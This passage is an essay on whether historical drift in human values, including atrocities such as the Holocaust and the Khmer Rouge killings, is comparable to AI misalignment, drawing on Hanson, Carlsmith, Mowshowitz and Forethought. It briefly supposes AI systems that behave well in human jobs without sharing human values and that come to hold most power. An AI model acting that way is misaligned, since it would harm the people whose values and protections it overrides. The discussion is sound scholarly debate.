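Frank Lantz, a game designer, summarised several of Hanson's recorded conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Lantz paraphrased the speakers, so the following exchanges with Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson show their positions but not their exact words.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace asks whether human values have changed that much. She suggests that values people hold as means to other things change a lot, while core values, such as experiencing happiness, hardly change. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that people know which of their goals are fundamental. For example, they may not know whether they want money so that others will like them or want to be liked so that they can make money.

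Hanson has elsewhere made a distinction similar to Grace's. The summary of his talk in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* distinguishes the fixed values that anchor decisions in decision theory from the more changeable things people often call values, such as the symbols of a faction. If most recorded change is in the changeable kind, Grace could be right about core values even though Hanson's examples are all true. But neither offers a way to measure core values separately, and the answer depends partly on how generally one describes a value.

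Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, proposes a better test, which is to ask how he would feel if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC spread across the galaxy. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would be mostly fine with it but not delighted, and he thinks the same of most past civilisations, though perhaps not all. This test is closer to what the three-goods example measures because it concerns how much of what he cares about would remain, rather than how many opinions he shares with the ancient Chinese.

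The example is odd, however, because no writing survives from China in 2000 BC and nobody knows much about what people there valued. The earliest substantial Chinese records, from about 1200 BC, describe kings sacrificing captives, sometimes hundreds at a time. Mowshowitz may be thinking more about families, feasts and craftsmen, all of which surely existed, than about the captives.

Hanson lists changes in values to argue that ancient people would dislike ours. In his view, they would see us neglecting their gods, family lineages and elders, talking back to authority, indulging ourselves and putting romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz answers that people once needed many of these customs for prosperity and order. He thinks most people from the past would come to approve of most of our values, including our rejection of slavery, if they had time to reflect.

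Aaronson, a computer scientist, cares more about speed. He thinks people can accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very different, because each generation can influence the next. The total change could still be large. If each generation kept 99% of the previous generation's values, and no lost values returned, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 generations, or 2,500 years.

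In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on this question, one commenter wrote that human values today do not seem very different from those of 150,000 years ago on "some more absolute scale". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, said in the same thread that values would certainly not drift "arbitrarily far" without new technology. He also thought new technology had changed societies more than drift in values had. He roughly estimated that, without technological and economic change, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as they did.

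Garfinkel also gives a reason to expect limits on human value change. Human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and an AI system need not have the same biases. Hanson, in a passage quoted in the same thread, saw no obvious limits to what culture could lead people to value. The broad agreement between countries on basic values, and between small societies on cooperation, supports Garfinkel. But biology still allows a wide range of values, including those that permitted slavery and the sacrifices.

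Hanson expects AI systems to be closer to us than critics assume, because companies will design them for jobs that people used to do. Carlsmith thinks this inference is hasty, because a system can learn to behave well in a human job without acquiring human values, and the laws that protect people may stop working if AI systems hold most of the power.

Carlsmith's main reply, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), is to grant Hanson's facts and argue that they give us no less reason to worry about AI. If our descendants would come to want things as worthless to us as paperclips even without AI, anyone who cares about the future would have reason to worry about human drift as well. Carlsmith also answers an objection Hanson might raise, that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Any creature is glad to have the values it has, he notes, even one that wants to maximise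 suffering, so he would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad after reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

A large historical drift in human values can't show that AI value errors are small, only that both are large. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks, and he is uneasy about anyone trying to control what future people want.

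### Which kind of error does the historical record resemble?

Much of the recorded change looks like a shift in how much weight people give to the same values. In Muncie, obedience lost support as a goal for children and independence gained it, but at both dates some mothers chose obedience and some chose independence. Europeans moved slightly towards self-direction and away from conformity, but kept all ten of Schwartz's basic values.

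Reweighting can lose a lot of value. If the shares of Muncie mothers who chose obedience and independence were the weights on two goods, the weights would have gone from 0.64 and 0.36 in 1924 to 0.18 and 0.82 in 1978. Measured by the earlier weights, a family that divided its efforts by the later ones would keep about 60% of the value under the product formula and 66% under the sum. The shares aren't actual weights, and parents value many other things, so these figures are only an illustration. An AI system whose only error was to misjudge such a balance by a few points could have values closer to ours than ours are to our great-grandparents'.

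Other changes, such as the abolition of slavery and white Americans' acceptance of Black relatives, look more like an extension of concern to more people. Such a change may look small to those who were already included, because all the old values remain, but it can mean nearly everything to those who had been excluded.

Factory farming shows how much harm people can do without changing whose interests they count. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year on factory farms, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Concern for animals probably didn't fall over that period. People had never given chickens' interests much weight, and new technology let them act on that indifference at a far greater scale.

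Religion, which British parents have often failed to pass on, is the closest thing in the record to a missing value. To a devout Christian of 1851 who put the worship of God above everything else, grandchildren who never prayed would have lost the most important good, however kind they were. Mowshowitz answers that much ancient worship was a kind of trade, and that a man who learned that sacrifices to Apollo brought no benefits would happily give them up. That may well be true of Apollo's worshippers, but it is much less convincing for people who loved God for his own sake.

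Most of the writers who call human change mild are secular and judge it by the things they still care about. Forethought points out that most religious views would count the present spread of unbelief as a moral catastrophe. A believer could reasonably say that an omission has already happened and that the people affected don't notice it.

No recorded change in human values resembles leaving out consciousness or adopting goals unrelated to human ones. Every well-documented society has had people who enjoyed food, company and stories and disliked pain. Human value change over the whole period is therefore small compared with the error of building a paperclip maker or an unconscious machine, but at least as large as the error of building a system that shares our values and weighs them somewhat differently.

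The historical record may understate how much the same differences in values would matter if people had more power. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people with different values to walkers who set out from one spot and can be far apart only after walking a long way. If two walkers' directions differ by 10 degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Two people who disagree about what makes a life good will still both want to cure malaria, but they might want very different things from a technology that could redesign every living creature, which no generation has had.

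### Mass atrocities

The people who committed mass murder are evidence against calling human variation mild. The Nazis and their collaborators killed about six million Jews, most of them between 1941 and 1944. Under the Khmer Rouge, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's population died in less than four years. Both happened far too quickly for new generations to have caused them.

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a study of a German police battalion of about 500, mostly middle-aged men from the Hamburg area who had grown up before Hitler came to power. In July 1942, before they shot about 1,500 Jews from the Polish village of Józefów, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Browning thought the rest stayed more out of conformity and deference to authority than out of hatred.

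These men might have given ordinary answers to a survey of basic values. Loyalty to the group and obedience to superiors are forms of cooperation that societies everywhere approve of. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, kept the familiar virtues but narrowed who they applied to, telling his officers to be honest, decent, loyal and comradely to people of their own blood and to nobody else.

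In terms of the three goods, the Nazis' error was an omission, because they gave their victims' welfare no weight. In one respect it was worse than the error of a machine that made paperclips. The machine would be indifferent to the people it killed, whereas the Nazis wanted Jews dead and used soldiers and trains to kill them in the middle of a war. The killers also loved music and their own children, but those values did not protect their victims.

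Mowshowitz allows for this by exempting some cultures from his claim, and Carlsmith asks whether some humans, such as Stalin, would also be bad to put in charge of the future. Carlsmith still thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. That is surely right about most people. Even a world under permanent Nazi rule would have contained people who fell in love and were curious about the stars, which a world of paperclips would not. But this comparison leaves out everyone the regime would have murdered or enslaved to create that world.

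MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. People who grew up under that regime might have seen the change as moral progress, so later surveys would not necessarily have recorded it as a loss. In fact, the Nazis held power for twelve years before people whose values had not changed in the same way defeated them. Humanity has survived differences in its values partly because nobody with the worst values has yet ruled everyone else permanently.
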